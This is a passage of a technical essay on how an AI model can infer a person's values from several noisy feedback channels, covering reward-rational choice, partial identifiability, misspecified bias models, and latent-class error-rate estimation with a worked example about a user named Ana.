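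The groundings contain substantial assumptions. If Ana deletes Tuesday's karaoke, her edit could mean a week without that booking or a life without karaoke, and the assistant would learn something different from each. What the assistant learns also depends on the option set. Taken literally, "Do not go into the water" permits a robot to stand still forever. The choice formula makes that reading less likely, because somebody who wanted the robot to stand still could have given a better instruction. But this only works if the learner knows which alternatives the speaker had in mind, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* warns that a wrong guess about them can lead to worse inferences.

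The paper justifies the exponential form by starting from a person who settles for options that fall short of the best by an average of ε. Many rules for choosing have that average shortfall. The exponential rule has the highest entropy among them, so it assumes the least beyond ε, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. This is a good reason to use the formula when ε is all one knows about a person, but it is no reason to expect Ana's errors to follow it. Her dread of cold water does not fit the formula, because it affects a few activities badly and the rest not at all.

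### Multiplying the evidence

To combine channels, the recipe gives channel i its own options Cᵢ, grounding ψᵢ and rationality parameter βᵢ, and multiplies the probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | R) = P(c₁ | R, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | R, Cₙ).

The multiplication is valid if the channels' errors are independent once R is given.

Suppose that Ana says she would like to go to the opera, turns it down when the assistant offers it, and deletes it from her schedule. With the scores used so far, each "yes" multiplies the odds that she values the opera by e^β, and each "no" divides them by e^β, so the known noise levels determine how much each channel counts when the channels disagree. If β is 2 for her reports, 1 for her choices and 1.5 for her corrections, and the odds start out even, they end at e^(2 − 1 − 1.5), or about 0.61 to one. The assistant should therefore put the probability that she values the opera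 at about 38%.

Knowing about a systematic bias changes the answer further. If the assistant knows that Ana says yes to anything cultured, her "yes" is equally likely whether or not she values the opera, so the assistant should not update the odds on it. The other two channels then bring the probability that she values the opera down to 8%. If the assistant instead mistook this habit for random noise, asked her about the opera ten times and treated each "yes" as an independent noisy choice, her reports alone would multiply the odds by e^20, or about 485 million.

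*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* points out that the product rule can fail, even with accurate models of each channel, when the person chooses which kind of feedback to give. If Ana can either delete a booking or complain about it, her choice between them is also evidence. This problem doesn't arise when an experimenter asks for demonstrations first and comparisons later, because the person then considers only one kind of feedback at a time. The paper models the choice between kinds of feedback as a further noisy choice with its own rationality parameter. In a simulated task, a person could redirect a robot or switch it off to keep it away from lava, and a learner that took account of the choice between the two had lower regret than one that ignored it. But when the simulated person chose at random, a learner that still treated the choice as evidence had high regret.

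A worked example in the same paper shows how quickly the possibilities can narrow when the person makes no errors. A robot arm has to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table, and there are 1,371 candidate weightings. The designer gives a rough reward function that works in two training environments, then an improved version of one path, then an answer to one comparison. Every weighting left after these three steps produces the right path in all four environments, including two not used in training. The feedback is derived from a true weighting chosen in advance, so the example shows how feedback can rule out candidates when the bias models are correct, but it doesn't test how people respond.

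### Channels that blur different distinctions

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) presents a more abstract way to compare channels. It describes a channel as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns the unlimited data the channel would produce. If f returns the same data for two reward functions, no amount of data from that channel can separate them, and they belong to the same group. These groups make up the channel's invariance partition.

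A channel f is no more ambiguous than a channel g if every pair of reward functions that produces the same data through f also does so through g, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Two channels are incomparable if each distinguishes some pair that the other doesn't. By Theorem 4.1, two incomparable channels together leave strictly less ambiguity than either leaves alone, because the combined data distinguish every pair that at least one of the channels distinguishes.

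This example uses only choir practice and lake swimming, which gives four candidate reward functions. Ana has the same quirks as before, but the assistant now knows them. She always skips the swim because of its cold start, and this week it is on the second page of her schedule, a page she never edits. For comparisons, the assistant shows her the pair in both orders.

| Choir / swim | Choices | Corrections | Comparisons |
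|---|---|---|---|
| + / + | Takes choir, skips swim | Keeps both | Picks whichever comes first |
| + / − | Takes choir, skips swim | Keeps both | Picks choir both times |
| − / + | Skips both | Deletes choir, keeps swim | Picks swim both times |
| − / − | Skips both | Deletes choir, keeps swim | Picks whichever comes first |

Her choices show only whether she values the choir. Her comparisons do not distinguish valuing both activities from valuing neither. Together the two channels separate all four candidates, although each channel's bias hides some information about her values.

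Her corrections add nothing to what the assistant can learn from her choices, however long it watches. The two biases have different causes, one cold water and the other a dislike of editing, but both hide the same fact. Even when the biases are known, one channel can make up for another only if it distinguishes reward functions that the other does not.

Theorem 4.1 also guarantees only an improvement, which may be small. If the assistant always listed the choir first, Ana would pick the swim only when she valued it and not the choir. Combining those comparisons with her choices would still leave two candidates, one in which she values both activities and one in which she values only the choir.

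Skalse and colleagues add the discouraging remark that, in a fixed environment, most channels seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity. Their theorems give an example. If a learner knows β and sees unlimited noisy demonstrations in one environment, R could still change by a potential (the shift of reward between earlier and later states described above) or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. Unlimited noisy comparisons between complete sequences of events leave only some of these changes open, so a learner who had all the comparisons would learn nothing more from the demonstrations.

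With limited data, combining demonstrations and comparisons can still save time. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* tested this with fifty true reward functions in eight simulated grid worlds, four for learning and four for evaluation. Demonstrations ruled out most candidate reward functions early, and comparisons were better for the later fine adjustments. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer queries than comparisons alone. Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data in several environments, as Amin and Singh did with their mazes, to reduce the ambiguity that remains however much data comes from one environment.

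The remaining ambiguity is often harmless as long as the assistant plans for the environment it learned in, because most of the reward functions that still fit the data lead to the same behaviour there. Skalse and colleagues prove that they can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. If reward can be moved between an action's possible outcomes without changing the data, the learned reward function may be essentially arbitrary wherever the probabilities of those outcomes have changed.

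### The scale and the sign of β

When the assistant knows β, Ana's mistakes help it learn how much more she values one option than another. Suppose values can now be any number, and she chooses the choir over an evening at home 88% of the time. By the formula, β times the difference in value is about 2, so if β is 1, the choir is worth 2 more than staying in. If she never made mistakes, the assistant would learn only which she preferred. Skalse and colleagues derive the general result that noisy comparisons of this kind reveal the sizes of rewards, while perfect ones reveal only their order. They caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and would not hold for many other kinds.

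If β is unknown, the data determine only the product of β and R. Combining channels helps with part of this problem. Suppose Ana goes to choir on 88% of the evenings when she could, and when the assistant asks whether she wants to go, she says yes 98% of the time.

| β for choices | β for reports | Value of choir over staying in | Predicted: goes | Predicted: says she wants to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
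| 1 | 2 | +2 | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 88% | 98% |
| −1 | −2 | −2 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | −2 | +2 | 88% | 2% |

Only the last row conflicts with the data. The two channels together show that β for reports is twice β for choices, so the two have the same sign. With n informative channels, there are 2^n ways to assign signs to their βs. If the channels overlap, the data reduce these to two. If the assistant saw her choices only among sports and heard her reports only about concerts, it could not determine even the ratio between the two βs.

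The common scale doesn't affect which activities the assistant should book. In the simpler version, where every activity scores +1 or −1, the size of the rewards fixes the scale anyway. That leaves the common sign, which no data of this kind can determine. The third row shows the reversed Ana from the relabelling argument.

Skalse and colleagues exclude her because their theorems take β as given and greater than zero. The derivation in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* includes her, since its shortfall ε can range from zero to the worst possible, and any shortfall greater than that of random choice makes β negative. A person with the largest possible shortfall is "anti-rational" and always picks the worst option. Requiring β to be positive is therefore the same as assuming that Ana does better than chance by her own standards.

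This is close to the constraint that the commenter on Armstrong's post thought would be enough. It is enough within this family of bias models, because the formula allows only one β per channel, and reversing the opera alone would require a negative β for the opera and a positive one for everything else. The assistant does not need to assume a positive β for every channel. If it assumes that Ana's choices do better than chance, and the β for her reports has the same sign, then her reports also do better than chance.

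### Fitting the noise level to each channel

Many systems set β to 1 or another constant for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to estimate β separately for each kind. Their simulated people moved through ten-by-ten grids whose squares each had one of four colours, and the unknown reward function gave each colour a value. The learner considered 1,000 candidate reward functions. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons, and emergency stops, in which the person halts a robot partway along its path.

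Ghosal and colleagues fitted β in a calibration phase. They gave the simulated person four reward functions that the learner knew, collected five responses to each, and chose the β that made those responses most likely. The learner then used this β to interpret five responses based on a reward function it did not know. When the simulated people followed the exponential formula, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and the learner did nearly as well as one that had the true β.

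Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person always chooses the best option, her true reward function is among the best-fitting candidates for every non-negative β. If she makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In Ana's case, one wrong answer about an activity multiplies the odds against its true sign by 2.7 if the assistant assumes a β of 1, and by 148 if it assumes a β of 5. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a lower β.

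They also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes correctly. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, people with an "extremal" bias attended mainly to the most intense moments, and optimistic people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the myopic and extremal biases but did nothing for optimism. In a test that combined myopia with the extremal bias, they measured regret on a scale where 0 means the best possible behaviour and 1 means behaviour no better than random:

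| What the learner assumed | Regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| β fitted by calibration | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| The true model of both biases | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Fitting gives a large but uncertain improvement. The gap of 0.26 between the first two learners is a little under twice its standard error if the runs are independent. The gap between fitting β and knowing the biases is well within the error here, though it was often wide in the tests with a single bias. With extreme myopia, the noise model reproduced the biased behaviour almost perfectly, but the learner still did worse than one that knew the bias, because nearly all the candidate reward functions fitted the behaviour about equally well. The assistant can learn from a fitted β how far to trust Ana's choices about swimming, but not that she overweights the first cold minute.

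One observation in the study supports the idea behind combining channels. A false belief about what will happen distorts a demonstration, which requires planning, but should not distort a comparison between two past sequences of events. If Ana overestimates the chance of sunshine, she will go to the lake too often, but this should not affect how she compares last Saturday's swim with last Sunday's choir practice. A learner that knew about this bias could ask for comparisons instead. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best kind of feedback to request depends on β. Even when all the kinds had the same β, demonstrations were more informative for careful people and comparisons for noisy ones. This counts against always starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons, the order that *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* had found best for people who make no errors.

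Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls slipped, which made demonstrations difficult. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β on the other four. Fitting helped with demonstrations but made no difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The errors came from real people, but the study was small and the researchers had assigned the goals.

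That feature is central to the method. Ghosal and colleagues say the method assumes that one can "incept" a reward function into somebody's head. To calibrate the assistant, Ana would have to play a planning game with published points, adopt those points as her goal, and make the same kinds of mistakes in the game as in her leisure. They mention that one could instead fit β to ordinary behaviour by averaging over the unknown reward functions. That would avoid the game but could not determine the sign.

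### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested a wider range of channels in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. Its six kinds of feedback were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that scored clusters of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between such clusters. A program derived the ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the true reward function, and took the demonstrations and corrections from agents already trained on that function. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, then used those models to train new agents.

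No single kind of feedback was best everywhere. Descriptions generally did well, even with added noise, while demonstrations did best in an environment with a swimming robot. The researchers then combined all six reward models, either by averaging their predictions or by weighting the more certain models more heavily. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged simulated robot learns to run, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback and clearly beat the average one. In Walker2d, a similar task with a walking robot, it did no better than the average one and sometimes worse. Preliminary experiments suggested that a well-chosen subset would do better than all six.

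These results show that adding channels can fail to help even under favourable conditions. All six channels reflected the same true reward function, and every reward model was built to treat a higher rating or a win in a comparison as better. The added errors were random noise, not systematic biases like Ana's snobbery or her dread of cold water. The experiment therefore tests how well one can combine noisy evidence whose meaning is known. It cannot show whether diverse channels make up for unknown systematic biases.

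In the same experiment, agreement between a learned reward function and the true one was a poor predictor of performance. In an environment with a human-shaped robot, agents trained on a reward model that correlated only weakly with the true rewards still came close to expert performance. This fits Skalse and colleagues' point that a learner can have the wrong reward function and still behave well in the environment where it learned. Good performance there is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the person's values.

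### When the assumed bias model is wrong

The benefits of knowing each channel's bias depend on the bias models being right, or nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such models will never be completely right outside very narrow domains, because a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. They therefore ask how much error the usual models can tolerate.

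The standard models are robust to some departures from their assumptions. But even a mild mistake about how actions lead to outcomes, or about the discount factor (the rate at which people give less weight to later rewards), can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function.

A slight error about discounting can matter a lot. Suppose the assistant believes that Ana multiplies the value of each later step by 0.9. It then cannot tell her real reward function from one that subtracts 100 points when she signs up for a swim and adds 111.1 points at the next step, because 0.9 × 111.1 is 100 and the two changes cancel. If her true discount factor is 0.89, the later points are worth only 98.9 to her, which leaves a deficit of about 1.1. If the assistant had settled on the altered reward function and later planned with the correct discount factor, this deficit would outweigh the +1 she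 gives to swimming, and the assistant would stop booking the swim. Larger shifts in the reward function would produce larger errors, and nothing in her behaviour limits the size of these shifts.

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. If Ana never saw the invitation to karaoke, an assistant that recorded a refusal would count it as evidence that she dislikes karaoke.

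Skalse and Abate also report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in inferred rewards when the bias model was wrong, and smaller errors as the model improved. Psychology can supply some of these improvements. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but there is evidence that they discount it hyperbolically, steeply at first and more gently later. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias model from data separately, before inferring rewards, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

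## What independent errors between channels can identify

An assistant without a correct bias model for each channel may still be able to estimate how reliable the channels are from how often they agree. Doctors have the same problem when they have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one to check them against. Statisticians have known for decades how to estimate the error rates of such tests if the errors are independent.

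### What makes errors independent

For any one activity, let R be +1 if Ana values it and −1 if she does not. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the answers that her choices, corrections and verbal reports give about it, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The errors are independent if, for both values of R,

P(X₁, X₂, X₃ | R) = P(X₁ | R) × P(X₂ | R) × P(X₃ | R).

The probabilities describe an activity picked at random from the hundred. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains conditional independence using blood tests. If we already know whether an animal has the disease, the result of one test does not change what we expect from another. Similarly, if we know that Ana values the lake swim, learning that she refused it should not change our estimate of how likely she is to delete it from her schedule.

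Different channels don't always have independent errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats, included two antibody tests. It did not treat their errors as independent, because both tests measure the same biological process. Even unrelated causes can produce errors on the same items. Suppose Ana refuses activities that start with cold water and deletes bookings that need a long drive. If most of the activities that start with cold water are at distant lakes, the errors in her choices and corrections will often fall on the same activities.

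Channels with independent errors can still be correlated overall. If both follow her values, they will agree more often than chance because they share that cause. Channels can also be uncorrelated overall without having independent errors. Suppose two channels are each right about 70% of activities but agree on only half of them. If she values half the activities and each channel errs equally often in both directions, the channels are uncorrelated overall. Yet they are both wrong about only 5% of activities, compared with 9% if their errors were independent, so each is more likely to be right where the other is wrong.

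### Three accuracies from three rates of agreement

Suppose Ana values half of her activities, and each channel is wrong equally often about the activities she values and those she doesn't. Her choices are right 90% of the time, her corrections 80% and her reports 70%. The assistant doesn't know any of these three figures, or whether Ana values any particular activity.

Rescaling accuracy as a = 2 × accuracy − 1 gives 1 for a channel that is always right, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a channel that is always wrong. The three channels have values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The agreement between two channels is defined here as the share of activities on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Two channels agree when both are right or both are wrong. With independent errors, choices and corrections agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of activities, so their agreement is 0.74 − 0.26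 = 0.48. This equals 0.8 × 0.6, and the agreement between any two channels with independent errors is likewise the product of their values of a.

| Pair of channels | Same answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and corrections | 74% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Choices and reports | 66% | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Corrections and reports | 62% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

With only choices and corrections, the assistant can calculate the product, 0.48, but not the two factors. Her choices could be 74% accurate and her corrections perfect, or the reverse. Any accuracy for choices from 74% to 100% fits, and so does any from 0% to 26%.

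A third channel supplies two more products, and the assistant can now cancel the factors it does not want:

a² for choices = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Taking the positive root gives 0.8, or an accuracy of 90%. The same method gives squares of 0.36 for corrections and 0.16 for reports. Their positive roots are 0.6 and 0.4, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%. The negative roots give accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which fit equally well if every sign in Ana's values is reversed. Mixtures of positive and negative roots don't fit, because all three agreements are positive.

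Assuming independent errors therefore lets the assistant rule out most of the relabellings that it could not rule out before. If it had the signs wrong for a random half of the activities, every channel would be right exactly half the time relative to the true values, and independent errors would make choices and corrections agree on 50% of activities. They agree on 74%, so the assistant could have those signs wrong only if the channels' errors were correlated.

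### From accuracies to individual activities

From the channel accuracies above, the assistant can calculate the probability that the majority is right about a particular activity, but it cannot determine which answers are wrong.

| Pattern of answers | Expected number of activities | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51 | 99% |
| Reports disagree with the other two | 23 | 94% |
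| Corrections disagree with the other two | 15 | 84% |
| Choices disagree with the other two | 11 | 51% |

An assistant that always followed the majority would get 90.2 activities right on average, hardly better than the 90 it would get from choices alone. The main benefit is that it can tell which conclusions are reliable. It can confidently book an activity that all three channels favour, and should ask more questions when Ana's choices contradict the other two channels.

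More activities would make the estimated accuracies more precise but would not change the probabilities in the last column. To become nearly certain about every sign, the assistant needs more channels with independent errors. With eleven such channels, each right only 70% of the time, a majority vote would give the right sign for about 92% of activities. Repeating a question within one channel does not improve accuracy in this way if Ana repeats the same mistake.

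A hundred activities is also a small sample for this calculation. By a standard approximation, the estimated accuracy of her choices would have a standard error of about eight percentage points. If corrections and reports happened to agree on 58 activities instead of 62, and the other two rates stayed the same, the estimate for choices would rise from 90% to 99%. If they agreed on 56, a² would be 1.28, which is impossible because a² cannot exceed 1.

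### Counting unknowns

The example assumes symmetric errors, which is a simplification. Ana's dread of cold water makes her refuse activities she values, but it does not make her accept ones she doesn't. A more general model gives each channel a false-negative rate, which is the share of activities she values that the channel classifies as not valued, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of activities she doesn't value that it classifies as valued. The share of all activities that she values is also unknown, so a model with n channels has 2n + 1 unknowns.

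The data are the frequencies of each pattern of answers. Three channels give eight patterns, but their shares add up to one, so the last share follows from the other seven. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* uses this count to show that three independent tests in one population supply seven pieces of information about seven unknowns. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the count for other numbers of tests.

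| Channels | Unknowns | Observed quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two channels therefore supply two fewer quantities than the model needs. Four channels supply six more than it needs, and an analyst can use the extra six to check whether the assumptions fit the data.

Having at least as many observed quantities as unknowns does not guarantee a unique answer. In the symmetric example with two channels, if the share of valued activities is known to be half, there are three observed quantities and only two unknowns, the channels' accuracies. But two of the observed quantities are the channels' rates of yes answers, which are 50% whatever the accuracies are. If Ana valued forty activities instead, the rate would be 42% for her choices and 44% for her corrections. The distances of these rates from 50% would give the ratio between the two values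 of a, and two channels with symmetric errors would then be enough for a unique answer, apart from total reversal.

*Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes a less obvious case, credited to Goodman. The model has three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables, which makes 14 unknowns and 15 observed quantities. The distributions it can produce have only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many settings of the unknowns lead to the same data, even though there are more observed quantities than unknowns.

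### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem replaces counting with a sufficient condition for three channels. Each channel has a table with one row per level of value and one column per possible answer. Each row lists the probabilities of the answers at that level. In the symmetric example, the rows for Ana's choices are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, which means that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If there are r levels of value and the three tables have Kruskal ranks I₁, I₂ and I₃, the condition is

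I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

When this condition holds and every level occurs among the activities, the data determine all the error rates and the share of activities at each level, but not which name belongs to which level. Kruskal also pointed out that with only two channels, the answer is never unique if there are two or more levels.

For Ana's two levels, the sum has to reach six. A table with two rows has a Kruskal rank of at most two, so all three channels must have rank two, which means each must respond at least somewhat to her values. If she reported yes 70% of the time whatever she valued, the two rows for reports would be the same, their Kruskal rank would be one, and the sum could reach only five. In the earlier calculation, both agreements involving reports would be zero, and the formula for choices would become zero divided by zero.

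The rank condition is sufficient for a unique solution but not always necessary. *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC* (ten Berge and Sidiropoulos, 2002), which is about a method for analysing three-way tables, describes cases where the solution is unique even though the ranks are too low to meet the condition.

Allman and her colleagues extended the theorem to any number of channels by sorting them into three bundles and treating each bundle as one channel with more possible answers. Suppose Ana had four levels of value and five yes-or-no channels. Two bundles would contain two channels each, giving four possible answers per bundle, and the third would contain the remaining channel, with two possible answers. The Kruskal ranks could then be 4, 4 and 2, which sum to the required ten. In general, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no channels are enough for r levels, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is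 three channels for two levels, five for three or four levels, and seven for five to eight. The number of levels must be known in advance.

Identifiability here is "generic" and "up to label swapping". Generic means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so error rates picked at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being an exception. Allman and colleagues argue that this is usually good enough for data analysis, and it explains why statisticians had used such models successfully even though they knew that strict identifiability failed. Generic identifiability is less reassuring when the error rates come from a person's habits, which aren't picked at random. Ana says yes to everything cultured whether or not she values it, so her reports about cultured activities are the kind of exception the theorem leaves out. Label swapping means that the r levels can exchange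 names in r! ways without changing the data. With two levels, one of the two ways reverses good and bad.

### Error rates without a known answer

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used conditional independence to build a practical method for medical records. According to Walter and Irwig, the data came from five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of the anaesthetists rated them three times. The method estimated each anaesthetist's error rates even though nobody knew the patients' true fitness.

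The EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call slow but sure, alternates between guessing the true answers and estimating the error rates. The assistant could start with a majority vote on each of Ana's activities. If the patterns of answers occur exactly as often as expected, her choices match the majority on 89 activities, her corrections on 85 and her reports on 77. These figures overstate the accuracy of corrections and reports, because each channel's own answers count towards the majority it is compared with. The assistant then uses the three figures to calculate the probability that each majority verdict is correct, and re-estimates the accuracies with those probabilities as weights. One round gives about 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds approach 90%, 80% and 70%.

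In a larger medical example, Walter and Irwig analysed the readings of three radiologists who had each examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Judged against the majority opinion, the radiologists missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. Correcting these figures with a model that assumes independent errors raises them to 24%, 36% and 25%. But the standard errors are between 11 and 17 percentage points, because the model estimates that only about 5% of the men had the condition, so there were few cases to miss. The two sets of figures are also consistent with each other. With three readers, the data were only just enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns, so they could not be used to test the assumption of independence.

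Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests. They apply both tests to two populations with different disease prevalences and assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations. This leaves six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences) and six observed quantities, three from each population.

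Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and that the false-negative rate was 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine. The sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis a bacterial culture had confirmed, and the Mantoux missed 3.0% of them and the Tine 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these figures, which is encouraging because Hui and Walter had suggested that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests on the arm are not an obvious example. However, the check covers only false negatives and uses patients from a study that also supplied data for the estimates.

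An assistant with only Ana's choices and corrections could use the same design. It might compare activities her close friends recommend with activities from a city brochure, provided she values a larger share of the friends' suggestions. Each channel's error rates would also have to be the same in both groups, which would be doubtful if her friends recommended mostly outdoor swimming.

### Why something has to vary

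All of these methods need many patients, X-rays or activities. Suppose the assistant studies only the opera, and repeats the offer and the question a thousand times each. Ana goes 10% of the time and says she wants to go 95% of the time. If she values the opera, her choices are right 10% of the time and her reports 95%. If she does not, her choices are right 90% of the time and her reports 5%. Under either explanation, independent errors imply that she both says yes and goes in 9.5% of the rounds, so comparing the channels round by round adds no information beyond their separate rates. A third channel would not help, because its rate of yes answers would also fit both explanations.

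For a single person with one fixed R, independence alone rules out no candidates. If each activity had its own error rates, the opera problem would arise separately for each of the hundred activities. The assistant could reverse each sign independently, so all 2^100 candidates would be possible again. The three-channel calculation worked because some activities were valued and others were not, and because each channel's error rates were the same for every activity. With constant error rates, the assistant can only reverse all hundred signs together.

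*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) gives a modern statement of Dawid and Skene's model that makes the assumption easy to see. Each item belongs to one hidden class, and each rater has a single table of error probabilities that applies to every item. Researchers now use such models for medical images, astronomical images and text labelled by many volunteers or paid workers. In these uses, the same raters judge many items in roughly the same way.

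The variation can also come from people. An assistant with a thousand users could compare their choices, corrections and reports about the opera alone, and estimate how often each channel is right about it. To apply those estimates to Ana, it would have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes as the other users, because an average over all users would not reveal a bias peculiar to her.

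Stability across activities is also a doubtful assumption. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) objects that Dawid and Skene's model adjusts for differences between raters but misses features of real rating data. The paper adds effects for each item's difficulty, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

In the lake swim example, the assistant applies an average error rate to an unusual item. Ana refuses the swim, but her corrections and reports both favour it. Using average accuracies, the assistant puts the probability that she values the swim at 51%. If it knew that she refuses everything that starts with cold water, it would ignore the refusal, and the other two channels would raise the probability to 90%. The average accuracies can be correct in both calculations, but the assistant can't infer from them why Ana refused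 the swim.

The assistant could sort the activities into groups and estimate separate error rates for each. This helps if the groups match Ana's biases, but it also brings back some of the ambiguity. If cultured activities are separated from the rest, either group can be reversed without the other, so there are four solutions instead of two. Ana's reports also provide no information about the cultured group because they are always yes, and the two remaining channels, choices and corrections, are too few to identify the error rates. Finer groups describe her biases better, but they contain fewer activities and need more assumptions to rule out the reversed solutions.

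### Choosing between the mirror solutions

Total reversal survives every calculation so far. In the general model with two error rates per channel, Hui and Walter describe the mirror solution exactly. If θ is the share of positive cases, α a test's false-positive rate and β its false-negative rate, then replacing (θ, α, β) by (1 − θ, 1 − β, 1 − α) gives the same data. For Ana, this exchanges the activities she values with the ones she does not. (This β is an error rate and has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

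Assuming each channel is right more often than not rules out the mirror solution, because reversal turns 90% accuracy into 10%. When all the agreements are positive, it is enough to assume this about one channel, as with the rationality parameters. Hui and Walter likewise restrict only the standard test, requiring 1 − α − β > 0, which they consider reasonable for any test of practical value. For Ana, this means she must say yes more often to an activity she values than to one she does not.

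The two conditions are the same when errors are symmetric, but they can select opposite solutions when errors are asymmetric. Suppose Ana values 90 of 100 activities, and says yes to 90% of those she values and 95% of those she does not. Her answers are correct for 81.5% of the activities, so the condition on accuracy selects her true values. But 1 − α − β is 1 − 0.95 − 0.10 = −0.05, so Hui and Walter's condition selects the reversed ones. The case is unusual, since she says yes slightly more often to activities she does not value, but it means that "better than chance" needs an exact definition before an assistant can rely on it.

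Software often makes this choice without drawing attention to it. Starting an EM algorithm from the majority opinion, as Walter and Irwig did, assumes that the majority is usually right. If the assistant started from the minority answer for each activity, the same steps would lead to accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. Pullin and colleagues' program instead uses a prior with a default accuracy of 60% and roughly the weight of eight earlier observations. They describe it as a weakly held belief that raters do better than a coin flip. More data do not reduce the prior's influence on the choice between the mirror solutions, because the two always fit equally well and their relative probability depends only on the prior.

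If the prior treats both solutions alike, no amount of data can decide between them. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, object strongly to using such a prior, because then neither the data nor the prior gives any basis for distinguishing a plausible explanation from an absurd one. An assistant with this prior could again guarantee no better performance than tossing a coin.

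### More than two levels of value

Suppose Ana can dislike, like or love an activity, and each channel gives one of the same three answers. Three channels are still enough in general, because each channel's table can have a Kruskal rank of three, for a total of nine, and the condition requires at least eight. But there are six ways to assign the names to the three levels, and beating chance no longer rules out the five wrong ones. The table gives an example for her reports.

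| True level | Says "dislike" | Says "like" | Says "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Likes | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Loves | 10% | 42% | 48% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and her reports do better at every level. If we swap the names "likes" and "loves" of the true levels, the reports are right 42% of the time for one and 40% for the other, so they still beat chance at every level. An assistant that accepted the swapped names would prefer activities she only likes to those she loves.

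Requiring more than half the answers to be right at every level would exclude all the wrong names, but Ana's reports about activities she loves do not meet that requirement. Swartz and colleagues propose four other conditions, any one of which is enough to fix the names. All four hold for the table above and fail after the exchange, but they differ in which people they describe. Suppose, for example, that Ana tends to understate her enthusiasm. She calls an activity she loves "like" 55% of the time and "love" only 40%, and she calls an activity she likes "like" 80% of the time and "love" 10%. Her answers about activities she dislikes do not change.

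| Condition | True of Ana when she understates |
|---|---|
| Answers become less likely the further they are from the true level | No |
| At each level, the right answer is likelier than any single wrong answer | No |
| For every two levels, the chances of a right answer add up to more than the chances of mistaking one level for the other | Yes |
| Each answer is likelier at its own level than at any other | Yes |

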